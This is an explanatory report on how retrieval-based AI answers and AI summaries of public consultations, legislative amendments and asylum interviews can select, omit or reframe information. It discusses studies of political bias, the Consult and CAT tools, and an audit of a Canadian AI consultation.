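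Models also favour some sources over others once they have the passages. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people and places, each attributed to an invented source. Overall, the models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Repeating a less trusted source's claim could reverse this order. In the parking dispute, a preference for official sources would favour the council, which is one of the parties, while repetition would favour the association, which supplied three of the six passages.

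### Left, centre and right sources in one answer

Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, kept the retrieved articles fixed and examined which of their facts reached the answer. Their test, PoliFrameQA, pairs each of 1,907 questions about US political news with a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning article on the same issue. The articles come from AllSides, which rates the political leaning of news outlets. A centre article falls between the other two politically but may still be slanted. The researchers kept only questions that each article could answer alone, so that no side would lose out for lack of information.

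They were looking for informational bias, which arises when the choice or emphasis of facts sways the reader, even if every fact is true. They had GPT-4o-mini answer each question three times, once from each article, and another model split these answers into about 71,400 single facts. A program classed about 47,000 of them as shared because they appeared on more than one side. For each of the remaining 24,400, a second program estimated whether the fact could sway a reader, given what the other two sides had reported. It labelled about 5,200 as biased and 19,200 as neutral.

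Ten annotators checked a sample of 594 one-sided facts, with five judging almost every fact. None saw bias in "Netanyahu is 70 years old", two of five saw it in "Mark Morgan expressed confidence", and four of five saw it in "His remarks indicate uncertainty". Overall agreement was moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was only 0.29 on a stricter statistic that accounts for most votes being "no". The program's agreement with the majority of annotators was 0.45, somewhat higher than a single annotator's agreement with the other four (0.35).

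The labels are about as reliable as one careful person's opinion, and they depend on where the cut-off is set. The program labelled a fact as biased when its estimate reached 0.30. With a cut-off of 0.25, it would have labelled 1,731 more facts as biased, an increase of about a third.

Each tested model then read all three articles and wrote one answer, which the researchers scored in three ways. Coverage is the share of the shared and neutral facts that the answer includes. The bias ratio is the share of the answer's facts that are on the biased list. Selective bias is the share of each side's biased facts that the answer includes, calculated separately for each side. If an answer contains 20 facts and two of them are biased, its bias ratio is 10%. If both came from a right-leaning article with four biased facts, selective bias for the right is 50%.

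| Model | Coverage | Bias ratio | Left's biased facts reproduced | Centre's | Right's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.7% | 11.3% | 62.0% | 65.6% | 67.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 47.6% | 7.6% | 55.2% | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 56.5% | 10.2% | 60.2% | 60.3% | 61.2% |
| TxGemma-9B | 54.2% | 10.8% | 48.7% | 48.5% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 54.6% | 10.9% | 56.5% | 52.4% | 54.2% |

GPT-4o-mini also wrote the reference answers, so its results can't be fairly compared with those of the other models. Every model reproduced around half or more of each side's biased facts, which is good evidence that slant in the sources carries over into answers. The evidence that models favour one side is much weaker. The other four models reproduced more of the right's biased facts than the centre's, but only by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, which is within the margin of error for each model. When the researchers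 generated new answers from three of the models, the gap changed direction for two of them.

Larger and newer models did no better. On a subset of 500 questions, the bias ratio ranged from 7.9% to 12.0% across eight models, including two with at least 70 billion parameters. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so the result may not hold for the strongest current systems.

Lai and colleagues also tried four ways of reducing the bias. Two changed only the prompt. One of these explained left, centre and right slants and asked for balance, and the other added a brief request for neutrality. The remaining two retrained the model on pairs of answers graded for bias. All four lowered both the bias ratio and coverage. With the brief request, Qwen2-7B's bias ratio fell from 10.0% to 6.7% and its coverage from 54.0% to 42.8%. Direct preference optimisation, one of the retraining methods, lowered the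 bias ratio to 2.4% and coverage to 20.6%.

The researchers conclude that the methods worked mainly by making answers include less. The retraining may have caused this because it favoured answers that reproduced fewer biased facts, and the easiest way to do that is to leave out facts of every kind. However, after direct preference optimisation, Qwen reproduced slightly more of each side's biased facts than before. Because its answers were also shorter, the bias ratio should have risen, and the researchers do not explain this discrepancy. Coverage clearly fell in any case, and an official who compared only bias ratios would choose the model that omitted the most.

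### Balancing what the model reads

Prompting a model for balance cannot give it documents that were not retrieved, so Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, changed which documents reached the model. They used 210 contested questions on 42 topics, with document collections that were factual but favoured one side. A small classifier labelled the 20 documents most similar to each question as supporting, opposing or neutral. The tool then passed on the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing documents and one neutral document. If a category had too few documents, the tool searched as far down as rank 50.

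A separate model scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. These are the average scores for the most tilted collections:

| What the model received | Collection tilted towards support | Collection tilted towards opposition |
|---|---|---|
| The five most similar documents | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| The same five, with an instruction to weigh both sides | +0.256 | −0.291 |
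| Two supporting, two opposing, one neutral | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| The balanced five, with the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The quota accounted for most of the effect in both directions. When the collection tilted towards opposition, the quota also did better than maximal marginal relevance, which left a score of −0.148. Five arguments for the same side can differ widely in wording, so a method that only avoids repetition may still select all five. When the collection tilted the other way, the two methods' results were too close to tell apart.

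The quota and instruction together did not make answers less complete, unlike the methods that Lai and colleagues tried. On a collection without the added tilt, an AI grader's average rating for coverage of arguments rose from 4.00 to 4.51 out of 5, while accuracy barely changed. Two people who compared 50 pairs of answers also preferred the balanced ones on average.

The average can be near zero even when individual answers are one-sided, because opposite slants cancel out. The quota also relies on the classifier, which mislabelled at least one of the five documents for 23% of the questions in one tilted collection and 31% in the other.

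### Whether each side should get equal space

Giving each side two places is also a default, and reasonable people disagree about it. Its defenders can point out that similarity search is not neutral either, because it tends to favour the side that publishes most and whose wording is closest to the question. A traders' association with a press officer will usually do better on both counts than a group of residents. A quota is easy to explain and check, and it does not require the vendor to decide who is right. A reviewer who reads both cases at least learns that there is a disagreement.

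One objection to the quota is that many questions don't have two equally good sides. In the parking example, showing three passages for each side makes the law look unsettled, though a court may have settled it. If one side has only weak documents, the system has to search further down the ranking to fill the quota, and then presents those documents beside strong ones. Equal space can also hide the size of a majority, as when 90% of residents oppose a scheme but the councillor sees two arguments for it and two against.

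Another objection is that someone has to define the sides. A resident who wants the bus lane only at rush hour neither supports nor opposes the scheme as drafted, and a classifier with three labels may mark the comment "neutral" or assign it to the wrong side. People on the same side may also disagree about another question, such as whether the council should spend the money on buses at all.

Zhao and colleagues measure fairness as balance between two groups, but only for questions they designed to have two equally plausible answers. They do not regard equal frequencies as a general requirement. They also note that a system that refuses every question scores as perfectly unbiased. Without retrieval, one of their models, Mistral, refused all the gender questions and scored exactly zero for bias.

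Equal space is easiest to defend when people disagree about values and no body has the authority to settle the matter. Yang and colleagues chose their questions by these criteria. Equal space is a poor default for questions of law or measurement, where the standing of a source and the quality of its evidence should count for more. A general-purpose tool receives both kinds of question, sometimes in one sentence, as when an officer asks whether a bus lane is "fair and lawful". Whoever sets up the tool has to decide which rule applies before anyone has seen the evidence.

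### Facts that an AI analyst can state but does not use

Equal space does not guarantee equal influence either, because a model can read a passage without that passage affecting its conclusion. *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) tested this with AI systems that read company filings and recommend whether to buy or sell shares.

For each of 12 US companies, the researchers wrote a paragraph disclosing a specific risk, such as a lawsuit settlement or a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They put it in a condensed filing and recorded the probability that the model would recommend selling. They then replaced the paragraph with each of five neutral ones of the same length. They measured the paragraph's influence on the recommendation as the difference between the first probability and the average of the other five. They varied the total length from 2,000 to 128,000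 tokens (words or parts of words) by adding accounting and legal text unrelated to the company. In a separate request, they asked the model directly what the filing disclosed about the risk.

At 2,000 tokens, the paragraph raised the main model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. The effect was 0.5 points at 8,000 tokens, 0.1 at 32,000, and 0.4 at 128,000. The last two effects were no larger than that of inserting an irrelevant paragraph. When asked directly, the model still stated the facts correctly for all 12 companies at every length.

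Liu and Liu also wrote seven versions of each risk, from almost harmless to near default. In the longest filings, the model still ranked most pairs of versions correctly by severity, but the gap between its recommendations for the mildest and worst versions shrank from 23 points to 4.

The main model has only 9 billion parameters. In a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family, the effect fell from 10.5 points to 3.4 at full length. In a commercial model, which was asked for the probability of default instead, it fell from 6.1 points to 3.2, but this test covered only 12 companies, so the decline could be chance. The researchers also used the 27-billion-parameter model to test the removal of genuine disclosures from 20 complete annual reports. In short excerpts, removing the disclosure changed the recommendation by 3.7 points on average, with a margin of error that just includes zero.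 In the complete reports, removing it made no measurable difference, although the model could state the disclosed facts in all 20 cases.

This weakens a check that reviewers often rely on. A manager who asks the tool about a loan condition and gets the right answer learns only that the model can find the condition when asked, but may assume that the recommendation took it into account.

Liu and Liu then changed how the main model worked through the filing. Repeating the paragraph word for word just before the decision had little effect. Having the model take notes on each section and decide from the notes removed the paragraph's influence at every length, even 2,000 tokens. The model filled its notes with revenue and expenses from the start of each section and usually ran out of space before it reached the risk. Asking the model about the specific risk first and placing its answer next to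 the final question, with the filing still available, raised the influence to 8.5 points at 128,000 tokens, and the results for all 12 companies moved in the expected direction.

That remedy adds another choice made before anyone reviews the recommendations. In the short filings, the remedy raised the paragraph's influence from 3.2 points to 12.6, and the experiment doesn't establish which figure gives the risk the right weight. Someone also has to know which risk to ask about. A firm that always asks about loan conditions may get recommendations that respond strongly to them and hardly at all to a lawsuit on page 90.

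## Summaries of public submissions and amendments

A retrieval tool passes only a few passages from a collection to the model. Officials who run a public consultation can't openly work that way, because people who respond expect someone to consider what they wrote, and courts may expect it too, as Lambeth council found with its traffic scheme. Tools for summarising consultations therefore process every response, but they still select when they group thousands of texts into a list of themes with a count beside each. The summary leaves out any point that fits none of the themes.

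The British government has built two tools of this kind. The Incubator for AI, a technical team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built Consult. The Department for Transport developed the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute and now uses it regularly, as Horton (2026) reported in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*. That department runs about 55 consultations a year, and a single one can bring in more than 100,000 free-text responses.

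### How thousands of responses become one page

Both tools work in roughly the same order as human analysts. Someone first has to decide what to do about duplicate responses. The model then proposes themes, officials edit the list, and the model assigns each response to any themes it mentions. The tool counts the results and an official writes the report.

DSIT's *Consult*, an official record of how the tool works, describes the steps in more detail. The model first adds background to the consultation question, then labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It extracts themes from batches of responses, merges the ones that overlap, and rewords any that favour one side. A consultation on advertising unhealthy food might produce the theme "freedom of choice", which could include responses from people who want to protect advertisers and from people who think advertising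 takes away children's freedom to choose. A minister who sees a count of 400 for that theme can't tell what those respondents wanted unless the report also shows how many of them agreed with the proposal.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a tool that runs several models over consultation responses in shuffled order and merges the themes they find. CAT also lists "golden insights", which are rare points that may matter for policy. Officials then read a random sample of responses and edit both lists. They can remove themes "deemed unimportant from a policy perspective". They have to write a comment justifying each theme in the final list, but the people who remove an objection may be the ones who drafted the policy.

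| Step | What it settles | Who usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Whether a copied letter counts once or many times | Whoever prepares the data |
| Proposing themes | Which concerns the tool can count, and how broad each one is | The model, under the developers' instructions |
| Editing themes | Which concerns to merge, reword or drop | Officials who work on the policy |
| Assigning responses | Which themes each response mentions | The model, sometimes with checks by staff |
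| Counting | Whether to count people or comments, and whether small themes appear | Developers and officials |
| Writing up | Order, emphasis and quotations | Officials, or a model they instruct |

Trials of PlanAI by several English planning authorities show that the method of counting responses can affect how much weight each person's views get. Greenwich council received 3,000 comments from 600 people, an average of five each. A count of comments gives someone who made twenty points twenty times the weight of someone who made one. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a blog post from the housing ministry (MHCLG), says that some of the tool's first reports didn't distinguish between issues that many people raised and issues that few did. The ministry describes the tool as impartial because it doesn't weight views, but giving equal weight to a resident, a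 developer and a public body with a legal right to be consulted is itself a choice, perhaps a good one.

### Whether 3,000 near-identical letters are one view

Suppose 3,000 supporters of a charity send a consultation the same standard letter, and another 2,000 people write their own responses, none of which mentions the charity's demand. The demand has 60% support if analysts count senders, but it appears in only one of 2,001 responses if they count distinct texts, in which case it probably won't appear in the report.

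In *Building the Canals Before the Flood*, Scully and Henderson (2026) argue for something close to the second method. They work for RadicalxChange, a non-profit that campaigns for new forms of public participation. They favour tools that group people by their opinions and look for positions with support in several groups. Ten thousand letters with the same message would then count as one view held by one group. This protects small groups from an organised majority, and an organiser gains nothing by collecting more signatures. But it also discounts people who agree with a letter and lack the time or confidence to write their own.

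A consultation isn't a vote, which is a problem for those who would count every sender. People choose whether to respond, so 60% of respondents may be a tiny and unusual part of the public. Partly for this reason, the Department for Transport tells its analysts to prefer phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact percentages.

Officials can report campaign letters and individual responses separately instead of choosing a single way to count them all. When the Department for Work and Pensions consulted on disability benefits in 2025, the Consult team processed responses from a campaign website as a separate set. A report can then state, for example, that 2,000 people wrote individually and 3,000 sent the same letter, and let readers decide how much weight to give the letter. This only works if later summaries keep both numbers, because a minister who receives one combined ranking of themes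 is relying on a counting method that someone else chose.

AI is also making it harder to tell what counts as a copy. Scully and Henderson describe a go-kart track in Sydney that asked its followers for help when it risked losing its lease. The followers used AI to help write 3,682 submissions on a planning application, compared with the city's previous record of 800. The operator boasted that the 345,000 words would take council staff 45 days to read.

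If each of the charity's 3,000 supporters asks a chatbot to make the case in fresh words, a duplicate remover that compares wording may count all 3,000 letters separately, whereas it would have counted the pasted version once. Looser matching catches more rewritten letters, but it also starts to merge letters from people who reached the same opinion independently.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service. Removing duplicates or limiting how often people can write may help with the number of requests, but not with longer and more legalistic letters. Scully and Henderson report that in nearly nine out of ten of the 84 cases, collected from eleven jurisdictions, a model drafted the text and a person sent it. Most of these floods therefore come from people with something to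 ask for, so a filter against bots would be the wrong remedy.

### How well the tools sort responses

Evaluations of Consult and CAT mostly use a measure called F1, which compares the themes that a tool assigns to a response with the themes that a person assigns. Precision, *P*, is the share of the tool's themes that the person also chose. Recall, *R*, is the share of the person's themes that the tool found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

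F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a reviewer assigns themes A, B and C and the tool assigns A and B, precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8. The evaluators average the F1 scores over all responses. An average of 1 would mean complete agreement.

| Test | Tool and people | People and each other |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures in Scotland | 0.76 | – |
| Consult, review of the water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
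| Consult, disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| CAT, 11 test questions that people had sorted separately | 0.75 | – |
| CAT, live use, with people correcting its answers | 0.93 | – |

The Scottish figure comes from the *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026), which reports that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. The figures for water come from the UK government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. According to the same release, Consult agreed with one or both groups of experts 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The two percentages are not comparable, because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

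The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) had 125 people check 87,738 responses about disability benefits. They made no changes to 73% of Consult's answers, and pairs of reviewers gave identical answers 65% of the time. The Incubator concludes that Consult's answers matched the reviewers' answers more closely than the reviewers' answers matched one another.

The test's design made that result likely. Every reviewer, including those in pairs, started from Consult's answer and ticked or unticked boxes. If a reviewer leaves 73% of answers alone, two reviewers working independently will both leave an answer alone only about 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73), and they may make different changes to the rest. Consult agrees with each reviewer more than they agree with each other because it supplied the starting point, and a worse tool could have had the same advantage. The campaign responses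 are another reason for caution. When pairs of reviewers checked them, Consult's F1 scores were 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the reviewers' 0.48 with each other. In a later round with single reviewers, Consult scored 0.86, and the evaluation doesn't explain the jump.

The starting point may affect how closely people agree with CAT. On the 11 test questions, analysts had sorted the responses without seeing CAT's answers, and its F1 score was 0.75 (range 0.62 to 0.90). In live use, when researchers corrected CAT's answers, the score was 0.93. Part of the gap may come from easier questions or better models, but people also tend to accept an answer that is already on the screen. The 0.75 figure is the better guide to how often CAT and an analyst would independently agree.

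The Department for Transport compared how often CAT agreed with people and how often people agreed with each other. It used ten questions and measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. CAT scored 0.56 with people, and people scored 0.52 with each other, but eight of the ten questions relied on paid online workers. When two of the department's own researchers separately sorted 50 responses to another question, they agreed with each other (0.77) more than CAT agreed with the human analysis (0.60). In an early test of Consult, two policy advisers also matched a senior colleague's choice of themes more often (70% to 73% of the time) than Consult did (62%). However, the advisers matched each other only 62% of the time, so even experienced staff differ a good deal.

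### The case for consistency

Officials who favour these tools can reasonably reply that the alternative for 50,000 responses is a large team working for months, whose members get tired and have different habits, rather than the careful researcher. In that early test of Consult, the advisers skipped responses, put labels in the wrong place or misread the method in 29 of 1,200 cases. A model applies the same instructions to the last response as to the first. Consult sorted the water responses in about two hours for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results. Teams that work by hand sometimes analyse only a sample of a very large consultation, whereas CAT processes every response.

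The evaluators also checked whether the tools treated some groups worse than others. Consult's score was almost the same for disabled and non-disabled respondents. CAT showed no consistent pattern by age, education, gender or first language, although its test included very few people over 70 or without qualifications.

In *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*, by the research foundation Nesta, 60% of the 144 members of the public who learned about Consult felt positive about its use and 18% felt negative. When asked to pick up to three safeguards, 85% chose human oversight and more than half chose clear records. Nesta advised departments to write down how they decided on the themes.

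The officials' case is fairly strong for sorting. But a consistent tool also repeats its mistakes, and a vendor's default can repeat them across councils. The tool also stays consistent only while its instructions stay the same. CAT's developers found that small changes to a prompt altered the tool's results, and they had to rewrite and retest the prompts whenever they changed models.

CAT gives each theme's share with a margin of error, which may make the figures look firmer than they are. It calculates the margin by repeatedly drawing samples from responses it has already sorted, so the margin shows how much the share might vary with a different set of respondents but doesn't allow for sorting mistakes. Questions in one live consultation averaged 25,600 responses. With that many, a theme at 10% gets a margin of about 0.4 percentage points, even if the tool has wrongly assigned the theme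 to hundreds of people.

### A good score on a bad list

A human analyst using the bus-lane tool's list of topics would probably file the shopkeeper's comment about losing customers under "parking", as the tool did, so the F1 score for that response would be 1. If both file every shopkeeper's comment there, the tool gets a perfect score, but the councillor never learns that shops expect to lose trade.

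F1 for sorting therefore measures agreement on a given list of themes, not whether the list is right. The Incubator for AI tried to check for missing themes by letting reviewers choose "None of the above". They chose it for 4.5% of responses, or roughly 3,200, which the Incubator takes as a sign that no common theme was missing. That is probably correct for concerns that fit no theme on the list, but it doesn't help with the shopkeeper's comment, which loosely fit one. The Incubator also found that reviewers' corrections moved a theme by only half a place in the ranking on average, but it left out themes with less than 5% of responses, which are the easiest to lose.

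CAT's developers tested its list by comparing the themes it generated for the 11 test questions with 165 themes that people had found. CAT found 75% of the human themes overall, and between 57% and 85% on individual questions. Only half of CAT's themes matched a human one. The evaluation doesn't show whether the rest were real concerns that people had overlooked, points they thought too minor to list, or inventions. In live use, 90% of the final themes came from CAT's first list, but officials had written the final list by editing CAT's.

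Mistakes in the list of themes carry over into the sorting, since a tool can't assign a theme it never proposed. The Department for Transport cites an experiment by Francis and colleagues (2024) in which models sorted responses under themes they had proposed themselves. The researchers compared the results with an entirely human analysis. The best F1 score was 0.45, much lower than the scores in the table above, which all come from tests that gave the tool and the people the same themes.

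Even a complete list of themes can be too coarse or too fine. When CAT's developers tried it on old consultations, they found that analysts had used very general themes such as "Benefits (general)" where CAT listed particular benefits. Either level of detail is acceptable, but the choice can decide what a minister sees. Suppose 12% of responses concern parking and the report omits themes below 5%. Parking appears if it is a single theme, but not if it is split evenly into residents' permits, disabled bays, deliveries and prices, because each of those has only 3%.

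Officials are supposed to catch missing themes when they read a sample of responses. CAT's guidance suggests reading 120 out of 5,000 if there are about 15 themes and each appears in at least 5% of responses. The chance that none of the 120 mentions a theme found in 5% of responses is 0.95¹²⁰, or 0.2%. For a concern in 1% of responses, which is still 50 people, the chance is 0.99¹²⁰, or 30%. Because the sample can easily miss a rare concern, its inclusion depends largely on whether CAT lists it as a golden insight and an official keeps it.

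*When Models Disagree* suggests having several models sort the same comments and sending a person the ones they sort differently. Its test used 1,260 comments on what shops must stock if they accept US food benefits. Disagreement between the models can reveal a vague theme, but they may all sort a shopkeeper's comment the same way, in which case this method wouldn't send it to a person.

### Small groups in the written summary

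The last step is to turn the counts into sentences, which a model may also do. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether they thought they held a minority view. Every model tested wrote summaries that represented participants who said yes less well than the rest. Some of this is unavoidable, since a short summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will say less about a small group. Whether a summary should be proportional depends again on what the consultation is for.

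Instructions can make summaries more balanced, but not reliably. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) told models to work out how many texts took each side before summarising them. On one measure of imbalance, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 30.8 to 27.3, but a small Llama model's rose from 28.0 to 33.9. These are older models, and the texts were tweets and product reviews.

AI summaries of public comments may be especially likely to leave out personal experience. In *DOCKET*, fewer than 1% of the claims that models made about proposed US rules drew on experience. The researchers expect summaries to show the same bias, so that an agency would read what a typical lawyer would have told it. This is a prediction, because they tested feedback that models wrote themselves, not summaries.

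### An audit of Canada's AI consultation

In 2025 the Canadian government asked the public about its planned AI strategy, and 11,383 people sent more than 64,600 answers to 26 questions. The department in charge, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, used several language models to classify the answers. It aimed for at least 90% accuracy, had staff check the work at several stages, and used the results in drafting a public report.

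Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared two six-sentence summaries from the report with the public's responses in English. The summary on education and skills was checked against 2,496 responses, and the one on safe AI and public trust against 2,757. Mahajan concludes that both summaries represented people worse than six randomly chosen responses would have, and that the people left out were mostly critics of AI.

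The audit turns every response and every summary sentence into a vector and uses the cosine similarity that retrieval tools use. Person *i*'s coverage score is the similarity between that person's response, *e*ᵢ, and the closest of the six sentences, *s*₁ to *s*₆:

*c*(*i*) = max cos(*e*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ), for *j* = 1 to 6

For the random baseline, Mahajan drew six responses at random, treated them as the summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage. Mahajan repeated this 2,000 times to get an average to compare with the official text.

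| | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage, official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average coverage, six random responses | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Difference | −9.1% | −8.0% |
| People counted as excluded | 16.9% | 15.3% |

The random responses have two advantages unrelated to fairness. People wrote them in the same informal style as the responses they are compared with, while the official sentences use policy language. Each response could also combine answers to three questions, which gave it more chances to resemble another. To check for the effect of style, Mahajan's methods include rewriting the official summary before scoring it, but the main text gives no result for this check. The statistical evidence also looks weaker than Mahajan suggests. Mahajan puts the chance of a random draw scoring so low at under one in a thousand, but the official summaries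 are only about two standard deviations below the random average, which would mean about one in fifty if the draws follow a bell curve.

The share of people excluded is even less informative. Mahajan counts someone as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average for that summary. In any bell-shaped set of scores, about 16% fall below that line, however good the summary is. If a better summary raised everyone's score by the same amount, the same people would still count as excluded. Moving the line to half a standard deviation below the average raises the share excluded for education to 31.8%, and moving it to two lowers the share to 1.6%.

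A relative cut-off can still show *who* had the lowest scores, and here the audit has more to offer. Mahajan grouped similar responses into clusters, and an AI model named each cluster after reading the ten most typical responses. These are the clusters that matter most for the claim about dissent:

| Topic | Cluster | People | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
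| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills for the digital economy | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 33.0% |
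| Trust | Building trust through education and regulation | 584 | 1.7% |

The table has clear exceptions to the pattern Mahajan calls "unambiguous". The education summary covered almost everyone in a sceptical cluster, and the trust summary left out half of a cluster that wanted transparency and regulation. The table also omits a sceptical cluster of 415 people who doubted that AI is trustworthy. Based on the published totals, at most about ten of them could have been excluded. One of the six sentences in the official trust summary covered strong scepticism and calls for strict regulation.

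A weaker form of the claim holds. If the two sceptical clusters count as dissent along with the four that criticise, oppose, distrust or reject AI, about 34% of dissenters on education had low coverage, against 8% of everyone else. On trust, the figures are about 30% and 8%. Dissenters were roughly four times as likely to have low coverage, a substantial difference but far smaller than the "up to 90 times" that Mahajan gets by comparing the extreme clusters.

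Low coverage also doesn't necessarily mean that the summary ignored someone. Mahajan gives the example of a person who writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession. If the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement", the score may be middling even though the summary includes a milder form of the point. In the audit, the best predictor of a low score was how far a response was from others in its cluster. Very short responses also scored lower. Some critics may have low scores because they rejected the question and wrote about something else. An official might consider such a response off-topic, while a critic might think it the most important thing to report, as with the resident who wrote "please don't do this" about the bus lane.

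The audit also found that about 80% of the key phrases in the summaries appeared in the responses, but only 13% and 18% of the phrases in the responses appeared in the summaries. Mahajan considers this inconsistent with compression in good faith, but any summary of that length would leave out most of the phrases. The responses contained about 2,270 different phrases on each topic, and six sentences had room for 30. One sentence in the education summary is more telling, because it presents opponents of a policy as people with a preference about its design. It reported that people emphasised critical thinking over narrow technical training, while the closest responses wanted critical thinking and the humanities to *replace* training in AI.

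The audit can't establish how much of this is due to AI. It compares only the original responses with the final report, so a concern could have disappeared when the models classified responses, when staff checked them or when someone drafted the report. There is also no summary by human analysts to compare with the report. Mahajan attributes the gaps to AI summarisation in general and doesn't blame the department, calling its consultation one of the most ambitious and transparent on AI policy so far. The department had published the responses under an open licence, which made an outside audit possible.

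### Amendments and mail in legislatures

Legislatures face a similar volume of text with less time to read it. French ministries have to respond to tens of thousands of amendments a year, averaging about two pages each. *LLaMandement* (2024) describes a version of the open model LLaMA that the French government adapted to summarise them. The ministries need to send each amendment to the right office, find similar amendments, and give staff a short summary so they can discuss it without going back to the full text. The model also helps draft bench memoranda, the notes that a minister uses during a debate.

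Because an amendment has a legal effect, an accurate summary of one can mislead more seriously than an accurate summary of a consultation response. Suppose an amendment extends a tax credit to rural pharmacies and pays for it by ending a relief for small farms. The summary "Extends the tax credit to rural pharmacies" is true, but a minister who relies on it won't expect the farmers' objections. Software that compares wording will also rate two amendments as nearly identical if they differ only in "may" and "must", although one gives an authority a power and the other a duty. Treating them as one can omit a proposed change to the law, whereas treating 3,000 copies of a letter as one loses only the count.

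AI-written drafts have been the main source of pressure on the US Congress so far. According to Scully and Henderson, requests to the office that drafts legislation for House members rose by 72% in the first sixty days of the current Congress, and the office's lawyers report that cleaning up AI-drafted text takes longer than starting afresh. Staff are also getting AI assistants that help them navigate congressional information. Scully and Henderson expect letters from constituents to be the next source of pressure. They have proposed a voluntary trial in five to ten members' offices, using tools that count how many different groups support a position.

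That default suits a planning officer looking for arguments better than it suits an elected member. Ten thousand constituents who send the same letter can also vote the same way, and a member may think representing them includes knowing how many sent it.

No one knows whether any of these summaries changes a vote. The evaluations of Consult and CAT compare labels, lists and rankings, and Mahajan compares a published summary with the responses behind it. None of them tested whether decision-makers decide differently when given two defensible summaries of the same record, so there is no measured flip rate for consultations. Amendments would be a good place to measure one, because legislatures record their votes and the full text is always available for comparison.

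## Summaries of evidence in courts and asylum cases

AI tools now summarise asylum interviews, and lawyers and judges use similar tools on case files. An official decides an asylum claim using the interview and information about the country the person fled. The claimant depends far more on that official than a resident does on the official reading a consultation summary, because a resident whose objection is left out can still complain to a councillor or vote. Interviews and case files are much shorter than 5,000 consultation comments, but one sentence in them can decide the case.

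### Two accurate summaries of one interview

In a hypothetical asylum interview, a teacher tells an official that police detained her overnight in January, after a demonstration. In April, after she spoke to a journalist, they held her for nine days, beat her and told her she would disappear if she spoke to one again. She first places the second arrest in March and then corrects herself. She stayed in the country for another four months because her mother was dying.

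One summary might read: "Police detained the claimant twice, first after a demonstration. She gave two dates for the second arrest. She stayed in the country for four months afterwards." Another might read: "Police held the claimant for nine days and beat her after she spoke to a journalist. She stayed four more months to nurse her dying mother. Police had also detained her once before."

Both summaries match the transcript, but the first omits the beating, the threat and the reason for the delay, and the second omits the threat and the mistaken date. An official who sees two conflicting dates first may read the rest of the file looking for more conflicts. "Police beat her" treats the event as established, while "she alleges that police beat her" leaves it in doubt. Neither wording is neutral, because the official often has to decide whether to believe the claimant. The teacher's lawyer would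 object to the first summary, but an official who considers inconsistencies a good test of honesty might object to the second.

### How often summaries change tone and emphasis

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured such shifts in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* by having four models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted any difference between the two labels as a change of framing. To check whether summaries favoured the opening of a text, they split each original into thirds and calculated the cosine similarity between the summary and each third. They counted a summary as favouring the opening if its similarity was more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle third.

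| Model | Framing changed, reviews | Framing changed, interviews | Opening favoured, reviews | Opening favoured, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |

On average across the four models, 21.86% of summaries changed the framing of the source text and 5.94% favoured its opening. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Some of the framing changes may also be labelling mistakes, since a text near the border between neutral and negative could get either label.

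For every model and both kinds of text, more than half of the changes were towards neutral, and in the news interviews the most common change was from negative to neutral. Complete reversals, from positive to negative or the other way round, made up less than 1% of interview summaries and between 1.6% and 4% of review summaries. The equivalent in an asylum case would be a summary that describes nine days of beatings in a neutral tone, though Alessa and colleagues did not test asylum interviews or anything similar.

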